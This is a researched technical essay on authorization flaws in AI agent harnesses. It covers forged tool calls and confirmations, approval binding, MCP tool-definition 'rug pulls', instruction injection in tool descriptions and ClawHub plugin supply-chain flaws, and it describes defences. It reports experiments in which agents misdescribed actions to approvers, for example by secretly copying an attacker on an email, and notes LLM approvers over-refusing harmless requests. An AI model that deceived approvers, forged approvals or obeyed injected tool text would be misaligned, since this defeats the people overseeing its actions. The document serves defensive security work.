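Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's hosted service for running agents. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), AgentCore's harness could take a tool call from the last message of a request, which the caller had supplied, and run it without consulting the model. The caller had to be logged in and could use only the tools the operator had configured on that harness. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.1 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the CVSS scale, and INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) lists it as high under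 version 4.0.

An attacker limited to the agent's configured tools could still do harm, because those tools do the agent's work. Suppose a shop's support assistant can issue refunds, and its instructions tell the model when a customer deserves one. A logged-in customer should only be able to ask for a refund, but this flaw could have let them use the refund tool directly, without persuading the model.

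Before a request reaches the agent loop, AWS's service now rejects any tool call that the caller put in the last message, so it doesn't have to tell real calls from forged ones. AWS made the change on its own servers by 31 July 2026, so customers had nothing to install. The bulletin doesn't mention earlier messages. If callers can still supply those, a false entry could mislead the model about what it has already done.

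Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is an open-source kit for building agents. Its documentation page *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* shows how to require confirmation for a tool, such as one that pays reimbursements. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) explains that an attacker who could add or change events in a session's history could forge the confirmation and make the kit run a tool nobody had authorized. Google fixed this in version 2.5.0 of the Python package.

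Google rated the flaw 9.3, or critical, under CVSS 4.0. *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), did not include NVD's own assessment. Google assumed an attacker with no privileges, which fits an application that accepts histories from the public. If only the server writes the history, the attacker first needs another way in, so the score probably overstates the danger. OSV lists affected versions back to 0.1.0, but Google (2025) added the confirmation flow only in version 1.14.0, so the earliest listed versions were probably never vulnerable.

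### What must match before an approval counts

The vulnerability record names three checks that ADK lacked. With them in place, the harness accepts an approval only if:

1. the tool belongs to this agent;
2. the tool needs approval;
3. the tool's name and arguments equal those of the call that the harness recorded when it asked.

In symbols, let *T* be the agent's set of tools, and let (*tᵢ*, *xᵢ*) be the tool and arguments that the harness recorded under identifier *i*. An approval for *i* that names tool *t* and arguments *x* counts only if

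*t* ∈ *T*, *t* needs approval, and (*t*, *x*) = (*tᵢ*, *xᵢ*).

Suppose a bakery's bookkeeping agent can look up invoices, mark them as checked and pay suppliers. Only payments need approval, and the owner has been asked to approve a €200 payment to a flour mill. The table shows what a forged approval could do if the harness left out one check and the other checks did not catch the forgery.

| Missing check | What could go wrong |
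|---|---|
| The tool belongs to this agent | The approval names the payroll agent's tool for changing bank details, and the harness runs it |
| The tool needs approval | The approval names the tool that marks invoices as checked, and the harness runs it although the agent never compared the invoice with the delivery |
| The name and arguments match | The owner approves €200 to the mill, and the harness pays €20,000 to someone else |

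The second check is needed because the harness never requests approval for a tool that doesn't require it, so an approval for such a tool can't be a response to a real request. Running the tool anyway lets an attacker start calls that the model never made.

The other checks are still needed alongside the third. A correctly working harness would only have recorded a call to one of the agent's own tools that needed approval, but the operator may have removed the payment tool while the request was waiting. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about stored results applies here, so the harness should check the current settings when the answer arrives.

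All of this depends on the recorded call, and an attacker who can write both the record and the approval can make them match. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested ADK 2.12.0, which was released after the fix. That version resisted all five mismatched confirmations sent through its normal route, but someone able to write to the session store could still change the arguments. In LangGraph and another kit, Agno, anyone holding the saved conversation could change the arguments and then resume with a bare approval. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding could be measured, three passed, ADK's passed in part and four failed.

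### Three ways to establish who wrote an entry

The simplest method is to keep the pending call on the server. The browser sends back only an identifier and the owner's yes or no, and the harness looks up the payment in its own records, so changes to the browser's copy of the history can't alter the amount. The operator has to run a database that every copy of the server can reach, and anyone who can write to that database can change what the owner has approved.

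A server record doesn't automatically prevent a second payment. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, restoring and resuming an earlier state of the run carried out the approved action twice. The approvals had no expiry date or one-time value, so the restored state showed them as unused. The harness needs to keep its list of used approvals outside the state that it restores.

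The second method leaves the history with the client but adds an authentication code, a short value that the server computes from an entry using a secret key. Without the key, a client can't produce a valid code for a new or altered entry. Vercel added such codes to its AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications. The SDK had a flaw much like Google's. It rebuilt approved calls from the client's history without checking whether the arguments fitted the tool or whether the tool needed approval. The repaired version checks both, and also verifies the code if the developer has configured a secret.

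According to AI SDK's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError*, verification fails if the client invented the approval, if someone changed the arguments after signing, or if the server's key has changed. The last case affects honest users because, if the operator replaces the key while the bakery's payment is waiting, the owner's approval will fail unless the server temporarily keeps accepting the old key.

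The secret is optional. Without it, none of the checks in Vercel's release notes establishes that the server ever asked for the approval, so a client could apparently submit a valid-looking payment as approved. This matters less if the user is entitled to make any payment the tool can make. It matters a lot for the shop's refunds, where approval only protects the customer from the model. To protect the shop from the customer, the server must separately check whether the customer may have the refund.

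A code also remains valid after its first use. TanStack warns that its browser-carried mode does not guarantee that calls can't be replayed or that each call runs exactly once. Adding codes would stop a client from altering the payment to the mill, but not from submitting the same payment again.

The third method is a one-time approval identifier tied to a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact action. The server stores the identifier, the hash, an expiry time and whether the approval has been used. Before running the call, it recomputes the hash and marks the identifier as used. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar gate that consumes a one-time permission in a ledger before the action runs.

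The methods also differ when an operator switches to another model provider, which may require converting the history to a new format:

| Method | What the server stores | Resuming a session | Replay | Switching model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server record | The full pending call | Needs access to the stored record | Prevented only if the server also tracks used approvals | No effect if the record uses the harness's own format |
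| Authentication code | A secret key | Works on any server with the key | Possible | Fails if conversion changes the signed data |
| One-time identifier and hash | Identifier, hash, expiry and use | Needs the store, but the client can carry the call | Prevented | Works if both formats reduce to the same standard form |

The standard form in the last row takes some care because programming languages can format decimal numbers differently. Kodathala and colleagues tested Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which formats them Python's way. Three of their five sample numbers would have produced a different hash in a program written in another language. The result would be a refused approval, which is inconvenient but safe.

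For payments, preventing a second use is worth the storage. Authentication codes work well for tools that are safe to run twice, especially when the operator would otherwise need no database. An operator can also combine the methods by having the browser carry a signed call and the server keep a list of used identifiers.

Requiring an exact match is a problem when users can change a call before approving it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that LangChain lets the user approve, edit or reject a call. If the bakery's owner lowers the payment to €180, the arguments no longer match the recorded call. The harness can handle this by recording the edited payment as a new call with its own identifier and hash.

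### Showing the user the payment that will run

Provenance shows that the owner approved something, but the owner may have seen a false description. Kodathala and colleagues used MCP's elicitation forms to produce identical questions for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. Both payments went through after the form was accepted. European rules for remote payments guard against this by requiring the payer's authentication code to be linked to the amount and payee on the screen, so that changing either one invalidates the code.

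Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies the same idea to agents and calls it Consent Integrity. It has four conditions:

1. A trusted program outside the agent, the mediator, describes the action to the user from the action itself.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go or what the action will destroy.
3. The agent cannot alter the request on the screen or answer it.
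4. No other action can run under that approval.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, ASU, along these lines. The bakery's payment would go through it as follows:

1. The agent sends the proposed payment to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine. The gateway converts it to a standard description Δ containing the tool, every argument, the payee, the session and an expiry time. The agent's own explanation is not part of Δ.
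2. The gateway computes the hash *h* = H(Δ), creates an approval identifier *i* and a random number *n*, and stores the pending payment.
3. The owner's phone shows a card that the gateway has generated from Δ. If the owner approves, the phone signs a value that, in simplified form, is H(*h*, *i*, *n*).
4. The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the stored Δ. If the agent has sent different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses.

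The card lists every recipient in its title, makes invisible characters visible, and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. The gateway runs its stored copy, so the agent cannot replace the payment after the owner has seen it.

Weng's mediator also ties approval to a hash, but it mainly handles shell commands, whose effects are harder to show. A payment's arguments include the amount and payee, but a command may run a script or contain encoded text. The mediator decodes what it can, reads the scripts that a command runs, and labels anything it can't analyse as uninspectable.

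### How well the defences worked

Binding worked as expected in tests by Kodathala and colleagues. When an approval covered a whole session instead of one action, attacks that changed the arguments or reused the approval succeeded every time, but ASU stopped all of them.

The display made a large difference when the agent lied. The researchers replayed 609 combinations of user tasks and injected tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. A simulated approver compared the displayed action with the user's task. 54% of attacks succeeded when the agent wrote the description, compared with 3% when the approver saw ASU's card. That 3% consisted entirely of attacks using actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval. But when the simulated approver believed any explanation from the agent that the card included, the success rate stayed at 54%. Removing the explanation lowered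 it to 5%.

The researchers also had 15 language models act as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. In one test, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in an attacker. All 15 models approved the email when they read the description and refused it when they read the card. The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none for the description. Most of these refusals cited placeholder text the researchers had used in place of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

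No real people approved requests in the experiments, and the researchers chose the simulated approvers' error rates. People may do much worse, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did when a dangerous command was on the screen. Flooding the simulated human approver with requests succeeded in 45 to 60% of trials despite ASU's limits. Using a phone instead of a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer had no measurable benefit, but none of the experiments included tampering with that computer's display, the attack a phone would help against.

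Weng tested the mediator on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs. It flagged 90.0% of the commands, about two-thirds of those only because it couldn't inspect them. The other 10.0% passed without a prompt, all of them using programs on the mediator's trusted list. On 28,798 examples of normal commands, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable, so it would prompt users about most of them. Lengthening the trusted list would reduce the prompts but let more abuse through.

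The mediator also refused all three commands that Weng swapped in after approval, though this shows little more than that the hash comparison works. Weng assumed rather than built the parts that would force every action through the mediator and keep the agent away from the approval screen.

### When the approved call has a different effect

Even an unchanged call can do more than the user expects. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) had Claude Code run an approved command that saves changes to a code repository. In 9 of 20 runs, a hook in the repository (a script that runs automatically before each save) added edits that the user had not meant to include. Wang then tested a token tied to the agent, session, tool and arguments. It stopped approvals from carrying over to another agent or session, but did not significantly reduce the hook's effect, because the command had not changed.

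A long wait for approval creates a similar problem, which *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls stale consent. Suppose the bakery's payment names the payee only as "flour mill", and someone changes the mill's saved account number before the owner answers. The call still matches its hash, but the money goes elsewhere. The harness can prevent this by looking up the account number before asking for approval and including it in both the card and the hash. For actions with less predictable effects, the paper proposes a trial run.

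An attacker can also divide a large payment into several, each too small to need approval. This attack succeeded every time against ASU when the operator had set no combined limit, and never when there was one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that shows the user what a pending action would complete together with earlier actions. At the bakery, a request to approve a fifth small payment could show the owner the total going to that payee.

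## Tool definitions that change after the user has approved them

A user's approval of an MCP server can last for months, and in that time the server can replace the tools the user agreed to. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) uses the term "rug pull" for a provider maliciously altering a tool after the user has consented to it. An attacker who takes over an honest server can make the same kind of change.

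### What the user approves

A user who connects a server typically sees the names of its tools and sometimes their descriptions. If the server runs on the user's machine, the harness also needs a configuration entry with the server's name and the command that starts it. The entry, the tool definitions and the server's code can each change without the others.

| What can change | Who can change it | What the harness can inspect |
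|---|---|---|
| The configuration entry | Anyone who can write to the file it is in | The whole entry |
| The tool definitions | Whoever controls the server | Every definition the server sends |
| The code behind the tools | Whoever controls the server or publishes its package | The package's files if the server is local, nothing if it is remote |

*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports that most harnesses start a registered local server at every launch without asking again. Some configuration entries also make the harness fetch the newest version of the server's package each time, so the user can get new code even though the entry hasn't changed.

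### What the protocol requires when tools change

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol allows a server's list of tools to change over time. Its tool definitions have no field for a version number or signature. A call identifies the tool only by name, so the harness has no standard way to request the version that the user approved.

A server that declares it will announce changes to its tool list should send a list-changed notification, but only to harnesses that have asked for one. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the harness opens a stream and lists the kinds of notification it wants, and the server replies with the ones it supports. The notification doesn't describe the change, so the harness has to request the list again.

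The specification never requires the harness to ask the user again. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, points out that the notification exists to refresh an outdated copy of the list. The code editor Zed uses it this way, automatically reloading a server's tools when the notification arrives (Sørnes and Zubiaga, *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*). Yao and colleagues found that Zed asks before each MCP call by default, so its users get another chance to object, unlike users of a harness that relies on one lasting approval.

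A dishonest server can also change its tools without sending a notification, so the harness cannot treat silence as evidence that nothing has changed. According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), the July revision requires servers to state how long a harness can treat a list as fresh. This saves unnecessary requests, but the server chooses the duration, so the harness cannot treat it as evidence that the tools are unchanged either.

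### Cursor's stored approval

MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) describes a flaw in versions up to 1.2.4 of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. After a user had approved a harmless MCP server, an attacker could replace the command in its configuration entry with a harmful one, and Cursor would run the new command without a warning or another prompt. The attacker needed write access to a project branch the user was working on, or the ability to write files on the user's machine. The flaw, CVE-2025-54136, has a CVSS 3.1 severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

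Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), who found the vulnerability, report in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied the user's approval to the entry's name. It did not check whether the command or its arguments had changed since the user approved them, so an attacker could change everything except the name.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, released in late July 2025. According to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), the fix requires approval every time someone modifies an entry. When Charikov and colleagues tested it, even adding a space triggered an approval prompt.

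As described, this fix covers only the configuration entry. If an approved entry fetches the newest version of a package, the publisher can still alter the code and tool definitions without changing the entry.

### Pinning a definition by its hash

A harness can similarly protect the definitions by pinning a hash of each one. The procedure below builds on pseudocode by Bhatt and colleagues.

1. **Canonical form.** The harness takes every field of a tool's definition and writes them in a standard layout, with a fixed order and no optional spacing. MCP sends definitions as JSON, a text format in which the same content can have its fields in a different order, and this step removes such differences.
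2. **Hash.** The harness computes a hash of the canonical form. When the user approves the tool, it stores the hash with the server's address or launch command, the tool's name and a copy of the definition.
3. **Comparison.** Each time the harness fetches the list, it computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one.
4. **Renewed consent.** If the hashes match, the model may use the tool. If they differ, the harness withholds the tool and shows the user the old and new definitions. It stores the new hash only if the user accepts the change.

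In symbols, let *d*₀ be the approved definition, *d* the one just received, *c* the conversion to canonical form and H the hash function. The tool stays available without a new approval only if

H(*c*(*d*)) = H(*c*(*d*₀)).

The canonical form must keep everything the model can read. If it removed unusual characters from the description, for example, a server could add or change them without changing the hash. The platform comparison in OpenClaw had to meet a similar condition. Cursor's fix is cautious and triggers a prompt even for an extra space between two fields, which makes no difference to the user or the model.

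The harness should give the model the same copy of the tool definitions that it hashed, because the server could return different definitions in response to a second request. Hashing each tool separately is better than hashing the whole list, because adding a tool then requires approval only for that tool.

The hash doesn't cover everything the server supplies. A definition contains only an icon's address, so the server can change the picture without changing the hash. The hash also doesn't cover error messages and other tool results, which the harness must still treat as untrusted. If the definition contained a false annotation when the user approved it, pinning preserves that annotation.

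### Two changes to one tool

In an example from *Notifications*, a guide to the Model Context Protocol's official TypeScript library, a server offers a tool described as "Run the weekly report", then changes the description to "Run the weekly report and email it" without changing the code. Suppose a second server keeps the original description but rewrites the code to email the report to an outsider.

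| | As approved | Edited description | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Run the weekly report | Run the weekly report and email it | Run the weekly report |
| What the code does | Queues the report | Queues the report | Queues the report and emails it to an outsider |
| Hash | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ |
| Harness with pinning | Runs the tool | Asks the user again | Runs the tool |

The edited description triggers a prompt even though the tool does what it did before. The prompt is still useful because the model will read the new description. It might now choose this tool when the user asks it to email a report, then wrongly tell the user that the email was sent.

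The changed code is much more dangerous, and pinning does not detect it. Pinning would also miss the undeclared side effects that Shi and colleagues found.

For a local server, the harness can also pin the package. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists content-addressable packaging among the remedies. This identifies a package by a hash of its contents, so changed code can't keep the old identifier. For a remote server, the harness would need evidence from someone who can inspect the code, such as a server attestation.

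### Instructions in the approved text

Tool definitions also enter the model's context, so they can carry injected instructions. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP does not restrict the free text in a tool's description or in the notes on its arguments. An instruction there can also affect how the model uses other tools. The user may have approved the definition without seeing the instruction because, as Rashidi notes, MCP does not require the approval screen to match what the model receives. Cursor later had a related flaw in its installation process, which could conceal the command the user was accepting, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025). Filtering out suspicious wording is not enough, since the filter Rashidi tested missed four of eight attacks. The harness should show the user the full text, make invisible characters visible, and send the model only what it has shown, so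 that pinning does not preserve an instruction the user never saw.

### Signed and versioned definitions

Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), in which the tool's provider signs each definition with a private key. The provider gives harnesses the matching public key, for example through a trusted registry. The signature covers the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. If the provider changes any of these, it must issue a new version with a new signature.

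The harness first verifies the signature, then compares the definition with the one the user approved:

| What the harness receives | What ETDI's pseudo-code does |
|---|---|
| A definition with an invalid signature | Rejects it |
| The approved version with the same content | Continues without asking |
| The approved version with different content | Asks the user again |
| A newer version | Asks the user to approve it |
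| An older version | Logs a warning and leaves the decision to the harness's policy |

In the third case, which the pseudo-code labels as tampering, the provider or someone with its key must have signed two different definitions under one version number, because an outsider's changes would already have failed the signature check. A harness would be justified in refusing such a tool outright.

The version number is useful in the last case because an attacker could resend an old definition whose signature is still valid. With plain pinning, the harness would detect that the definition had changed but not that it was out of date.

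ETDI requires much more work than plain pinning, particularly from providers:

| | Plain pinning | ETDI |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the server's provider | None | Protect a signing key, sign every definition and maintain version numbers |
| Work for the harness | Store hashes and ask about changes | The same, plus obtain trusted public keys, verify signatures and handle unsigned tools and old versions |
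| Evidence of who wrote the definition | None | The signature, if the harness has the right public key |
| Change in code behind the same definition | Missed | Missed, unless it also changes a signed hash of the interface |

The signed hash in the last row is optional. It covers the API contract, a formal description of the requests the tool's underlying service accepts and the responses it returns. If the report tool's service needed a new field, the contract and its hash would change. But the service could start secretly emailing the report to an outsider without any change to the contract. The provider also supplies the hash, so a dishonest provider could leave the old value in place.

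ETDI therefore has trouble detecting an attack that Bhatt and colleagues use as an example. In it, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading them, while still reporting its version as 1.0. ETDI requires a new version when a tool's functionality changes, but the harness cannot tell that a provider has broken this rule if the definition stays the same. Stopping the tool would require limiting which files it can read.

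The signature helps most when an attacker takes over a server but not the signing key. The attacker can't alter the definitions but can still replace the code behind them. ETDI requires the user to approve every new version, so signatures don't reduce the number of prompts. A harness could skip the prompt when the same provider signs an update, but that would let through a rug pull by the provider.

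Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that ETDI adds delays, requires key management, and needs broad adoption by both tool providers and harnesses. They published an implementation but reported no measurements of the delays or of how users respond to the prompts. Plain pinning is the better first step because it works even if only one harness adopts it.

### What renewed approval costs

Both methods require the user's approval again after harmless edits. A provider who corrects a spelling mistake in 20 tool descriptions would trigger 20 prompts if the harness prompted for each tool separately. A long run of prompts could make users miss a change that matters, as with Anthropic's paid testers. The harness can reduce the burden by showing all of an update's changes on one screen and highlighting the words that differ. It can't safely leave descriptions out of the hash, because the model reads them.

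Pinning can also delay security fixes. If an MCP server removed the namespace argument from a memory tool, as AWS reportedly did in Strands, the tool's input schema would change, and so would its hash. A remote server would already be running the fixed code, so the user would only lose access to the tool until someone approved the new definition. But if the server were local and the harness had also pinned its package, the flawed code would keep running until that approval. A company can shorten the delay by having one team review updates for all its users, which also helps when agents run overnight and no user is there to approve a change.

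Some servers have good reasons to offer different tools to different users or at different times. One participant in *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, describes three such designs. The July 2026 revision restricts them. A server's tool list may now vary with the authorization sent in a request, but not between connections or as a side effect of earlier requests.

| How the list varies | Under the July 2026 revision |
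|---|---|
| The user logs in and gets additional tools | Allowed if the new list depends on the authorization in the request |
| The server offers one tool for discovering the others, then adds them when the user or agent opts in | Not allowed if an earlier request on the connection changes the list |
| The server detects the type of project and offers matching tools | Not allowed if the list depends on the connection |

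Servers that follow older revisions may still use all three designs. Hashing each tool separately handles most of this variation, because a tool that disappears and later returns unchanged still matches its pinned hash.

A tool whose definition varies by user is harder to pin. Suppose a sales database's search tool has a description that lists the fields the current employee may search. If two employees with different lists share a harness that stores one pin per tool, each will trigger a new approval prompt after the other has used the tool. The harness can avoid this by storing a separate pin for each account, but it must identify the account from its own login records. If the server could choose which account's pin applied, it could show one employee a definition that only the other had approved.

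## OpenClaw plugins: publisher names, package metadata and code that runs inside the harness

A local MCP server runs as a separate program, even if the harness can't tell what its code does. OpenClaw instead loads a plugin's code into its own process, the same running program that contains its guards. In OSV's advisory *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), the maintainers say that plugins are trusted code and already have the same operating-system privileges as OpenClaw.

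The advisory concerns a helper function that runs system commands for plugins. The maintainers argue that the function adds no power because plugins can already run commands without it. They are right, but the advisory still gives a severity score of 6.9 and lists 2026.2.19 as the patched version. The only change the advisory describes is a clearer explanation in the security policy. Someone who looks only at the version number could easily conclude that the update restricts what plugins can do.

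### Why installation is the boundary

The earlier test for guards assumed that a reporter cannot write *h*, the facts that the harness establishes for itself. A plugin inside the harness's process can break this assumption because it shares memory with the guard. It may be able to change a stored approval or replace the function that asks the user. It can also delete a file without making a tool call for the guard to check.

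Before OpenClaw loads a plugin, the plugin is only a set of files that OpenClaw can inspect, compare with a record or reject without interference from the plugin. The decision to install and load a plugin is therefore the main trust boundary, because later checks in the same process work only if the plugin does not tamper with them.

OpenClaw's security policy also puts the trust boundary at installing or enabling a plugin. After that, the plugin has the same trust as other local code, so the maintainers expect it to read files and run commands. They accept a report only if it shows that someone bypassed a boundary, for example by loading a plugin without authorization. In a blog post, OpenClaw's creator lists "plugins execute code" among the false reports the project receives. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 reports and closed 746 as invalid. This policy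 may partly explain why plugins and skills made up only 6% of the advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied, since harm done by an installed plugin does not normally qualify.

The same post argues that moving functions out of OpenClaw's core and into plugins reduces the attack surface and makes the boundary clearer. That is true for people who need only a few of those functions. Someone who installs all of them as plugins has just as much code running in the OpenClaw process, possibly from more publishers.

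Suppose a bakery's owner wants a plugin that collects invoices from an accounting service. The installation goes through four steps:

1. The owner finds the plugin on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and judges it partly by its publisher's name.
2. ClawHub scans the release for signs of malicious code and shows the result.
3. OpenClaw downloads the package and reads its metadata, in which the author specifies, among other things, where the code to load is.
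4. OpenClaw loads that code, which then has all of OpenClaw's privileges.

The maintainers advise owners to install only trusted plugins and to list the plugins' IDs in the `plugins.allow` setting. This helps against unexpected plugins, but a plugin's ID stays the same when its publisher changes the code.

### Publisher names on ClawHub

Many ClawHub plugins have names of the form @owner/plugin, where the part before the slash, the scope, is meant to show who published the plugin. Underhill (2026) reports in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* that researchers at Manifold Security found 557 such names among ClawHub's 1,508 plugins. Twenty-three of them used the scope @openclaw or @clawhub but belonged to unrelated accounts. Registering a misleading scope like this is called scope squatting.

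All 23 plugins could execute code. One was called @openclaw/security-gate, which an owner could easily mistake for an official safety feature. Others could make payments or export an agent's configuration. Manifold's researchers reviewed all 23 by hand and found no malicious code, so the names may have been careless rather than deceptive. An attacker could still use such a name to attract installations, then add harmful code in an update.

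ClawHub already had a rule against these names. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a plugin's scope must match the account that publishes it, and the server rejects releases that don't match. But Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* reports that ClawHub had not reserved the official scopes for their owners across all existing packages. This suggests that the check on new releases missed older packages and left their misleading names in place.

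ClawHub's scanner results concerned the plugins' code, so they were no substitute for checking ownership. VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* reports that the scanner marked 17 of the 23 plugins as clean and 6 as suspicious. The security-gate plugin was among the clean ones, and a user could reasonably have taken that result as support for the false impression that OpenClaw had published it.

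Manifold reported the problem on 17 June 2026, and ClawHub had removed the plugins from public view by 19 June. That protected new users, but hiding a plugin does not remove it from machines that already have it. Existing users would have to check the publisher themselves or hear from ClawHub.

ClawHub also introduced a procedure for disputed names, described in OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*. A claimant can submit evidence such as a project's GitHub history, control of a web domain or ownership of the same scope in another package registry. Staff can then transfer the name, hide the plugin, ask for more proof or decline the request. This helps when two parties both have a plausible claim, but someone has to notice the problem first. ClawHub could find mismatches between scopes and accounts automatically by checking every package in its catalogue.

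Even a complete check would prove only that the publisher controls the ClawHub account with that name. If a stranger registered an accounting company's name before the company did, the stranger's account and plugin scope would match. ClawHub needs outside evidence that a plugin comes from the company, such as proof that the account holder controls the company's web domain. It could request this before marking a publisher as verified and still let hobbyists without a domain publish under their own accounts.

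### Scanned files and loaded files

Even if the publisher's name is correct, OpenClaw may load files that ClawHub did not scan. In CVE-2026-53810, a package's metadata could direct OpenClaw to hidden content in the package that had not gone through the expected scan. Corgea's *OpenClaw's marketplace runtime extension metadata could point at unscanned payloads* reproduces the maintainers' advisory on this flaw. The package's author could have the scanner examine harmless files while OpenClaw ran others.

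OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.18. VulnCheck's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Unscanned Marketplace Runtime Extension Metadata* rates its severity 7.7 out of 10.

The public records disagree about who the attacker is. NVD's *CVE-2026-53810 Detail* and VulnCheck both describe attackers with "trusted operator access" who manipulate the metadata. Such an attacker would gain little, because a trusted operator can already install plugins that run any code. The maintainers say the operator only selects the package, and the package redirects the loading. This is a much more realistic attack, in which a plugin's author deceives the person installing it. VulnCheck's score also fits the maintainers' account better, because it is based on an attacker with no privileges and some user interaction.

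The condition that failed can be stated simply. Let *L* be the set of files that OpenClaw loads from a package, and *S* the set that the scanner has examined. The scan covers the plugin only if

*L* ⊆ *S*.

The flaw arose because the author's metadata could change *L* without changing *S*. OpenClaw's device policy had a similar problem when the pin check and the command policy interpreted the same platform text differently. The plugin scanner could select files with the same code as the loader, or it could examine the whole package. The second option is simpler but may produce more false alarms, because packages often contain test files and libraries that the plugin never runs.

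The files OpenClaw installs must also match the files ClawHub scanned. According to GitLab's April advisory *ClawHub package downloads are not enforced with integrity verification* (2026), OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing the integrity data for the archive or its files. A clean scan is of little use if someone can replace the archive between the scan and the installation. ClawHub can prevent this by publishing a hash of each file it scans, so that OpenClaw can refuse any file whose hash was not published.

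This still only controls what OpenClaw itself loads. A running plugin can download more code, or read a data file and treat its contents as instructions. The scanner therefore has to look for code that loads other code and decide whether that loading is justified.

Scanning is also less reliable than a label like "clean" suggests. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described two malicious ClawHub skills from May 2026, one of which had the status "Pass". A skill is mainly a set of instructions for the agent, so this case is not evidence of how well ClawHub scans plugin code. False positives are common too. OpenClaw's creator reports that in about a month the team closed around 460 appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged as suspicious.

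OpenClaw's security roadmap would make ClawHub the authority on where its plugins come from and attach the evidence to each version. ClawHub could then mark one release as clean and a later one as malicious, and OpenClaw would refuse to install the malicious one. The maintainers are also considering a separate tier for trusted publishers. These plans mostly help with plugins from ClawHub. People can also install a plugin from GitHub, a private registry or a file that someone sends them, and the maintainers have not decided how scanning would cover those.

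### Plugins inside a project

A plugin could bypass the marketplace by being in a project the user had downloaded. GitLab's *Workspace plugin auto-discovery allowed code execution from cloned repositories* (2026) explains that OpenClaw automatically loaded plugins from a particular folder in the current project, so a malicious project's plugin ran as soon as the user started OpenClaw there. The flaw has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.3.12.

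In effect, OpenClaw treated the plugin's location as a sign that the user had chosen to install it. But any contributor to a project could put a plugin there, just as they could change the project's settings files, and a developer may download a project only to read its code. This flaw meets OpenClaw's own definition of a vulnerability because the plugin became trusted code without anyone deciding to trust it.

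To fix this, OpenClaw can list a plugin it finds in a project but should require the user's explicit approval before loading it. OpenClaw must also store the user's decision outside the project, because a malicious project could otherwise include a file recording that the user had already approved its plugin.

It is harder to decide how long the approval should last. *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) compares how several developer tools handle this. In VS Code, a user who trusts a project folder also trusts later changes to it, including malicious ones. The program direnv, which loads settings from a file in a project, pins approval to a hash of the file, so a changed file needs new approval. Pinning is safer for plugins in a shared project, but it would irritate someone developing their own plugin, who might change it dozens of times a day. OpenClaw could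 make an exception for a folder that only that person can write to.

About a month after the first fix, OpenClaw repaired a related flaw in how it looked up plugins. GitLab's *Channel setup catalog lookups could include untrusted workspace plugin shadows* (2026) describes the flaw, which affected chat channel setup. When OpenClaw searched the plugin catalogue, it could include an untrusted plugin from the current project, and that plugin could shadow, or replace, a catalogue entry. A user setting up a Slack connection might therefore have got the project's plugin instead of the expected one.

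This flaw has a severity of 6.5, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.4.10. It shows that a trust step at loading is not enough if another part of the program can choose the plugin by name. The lookup should search only the catalogue and other locations that the user has approved. Searching trusted locations before others would be weaker, because a project could still supply a plugin for any name missing from the trusted locations.

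### OX Security and Anthropic on local MCP servers

A public dispute in April 2026 concerned much the same question in MCP. A harness starts a local MCP server by running the command in the server's configuration entry, then exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, a method MCP calls stdio. Anyone who can write the command can therefore run a program on the machine, even if that program is not an MCP server.

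In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the security company OX Security argues that this is a design flaw that Anthropic, which created MCP, built into MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to add MCP to their products. The SDKs pass the command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. If it doesn't, the developer gets an error, but only after the command has run. OX wanted Anthropic to change the SDKs so that every product built on them would be protected.

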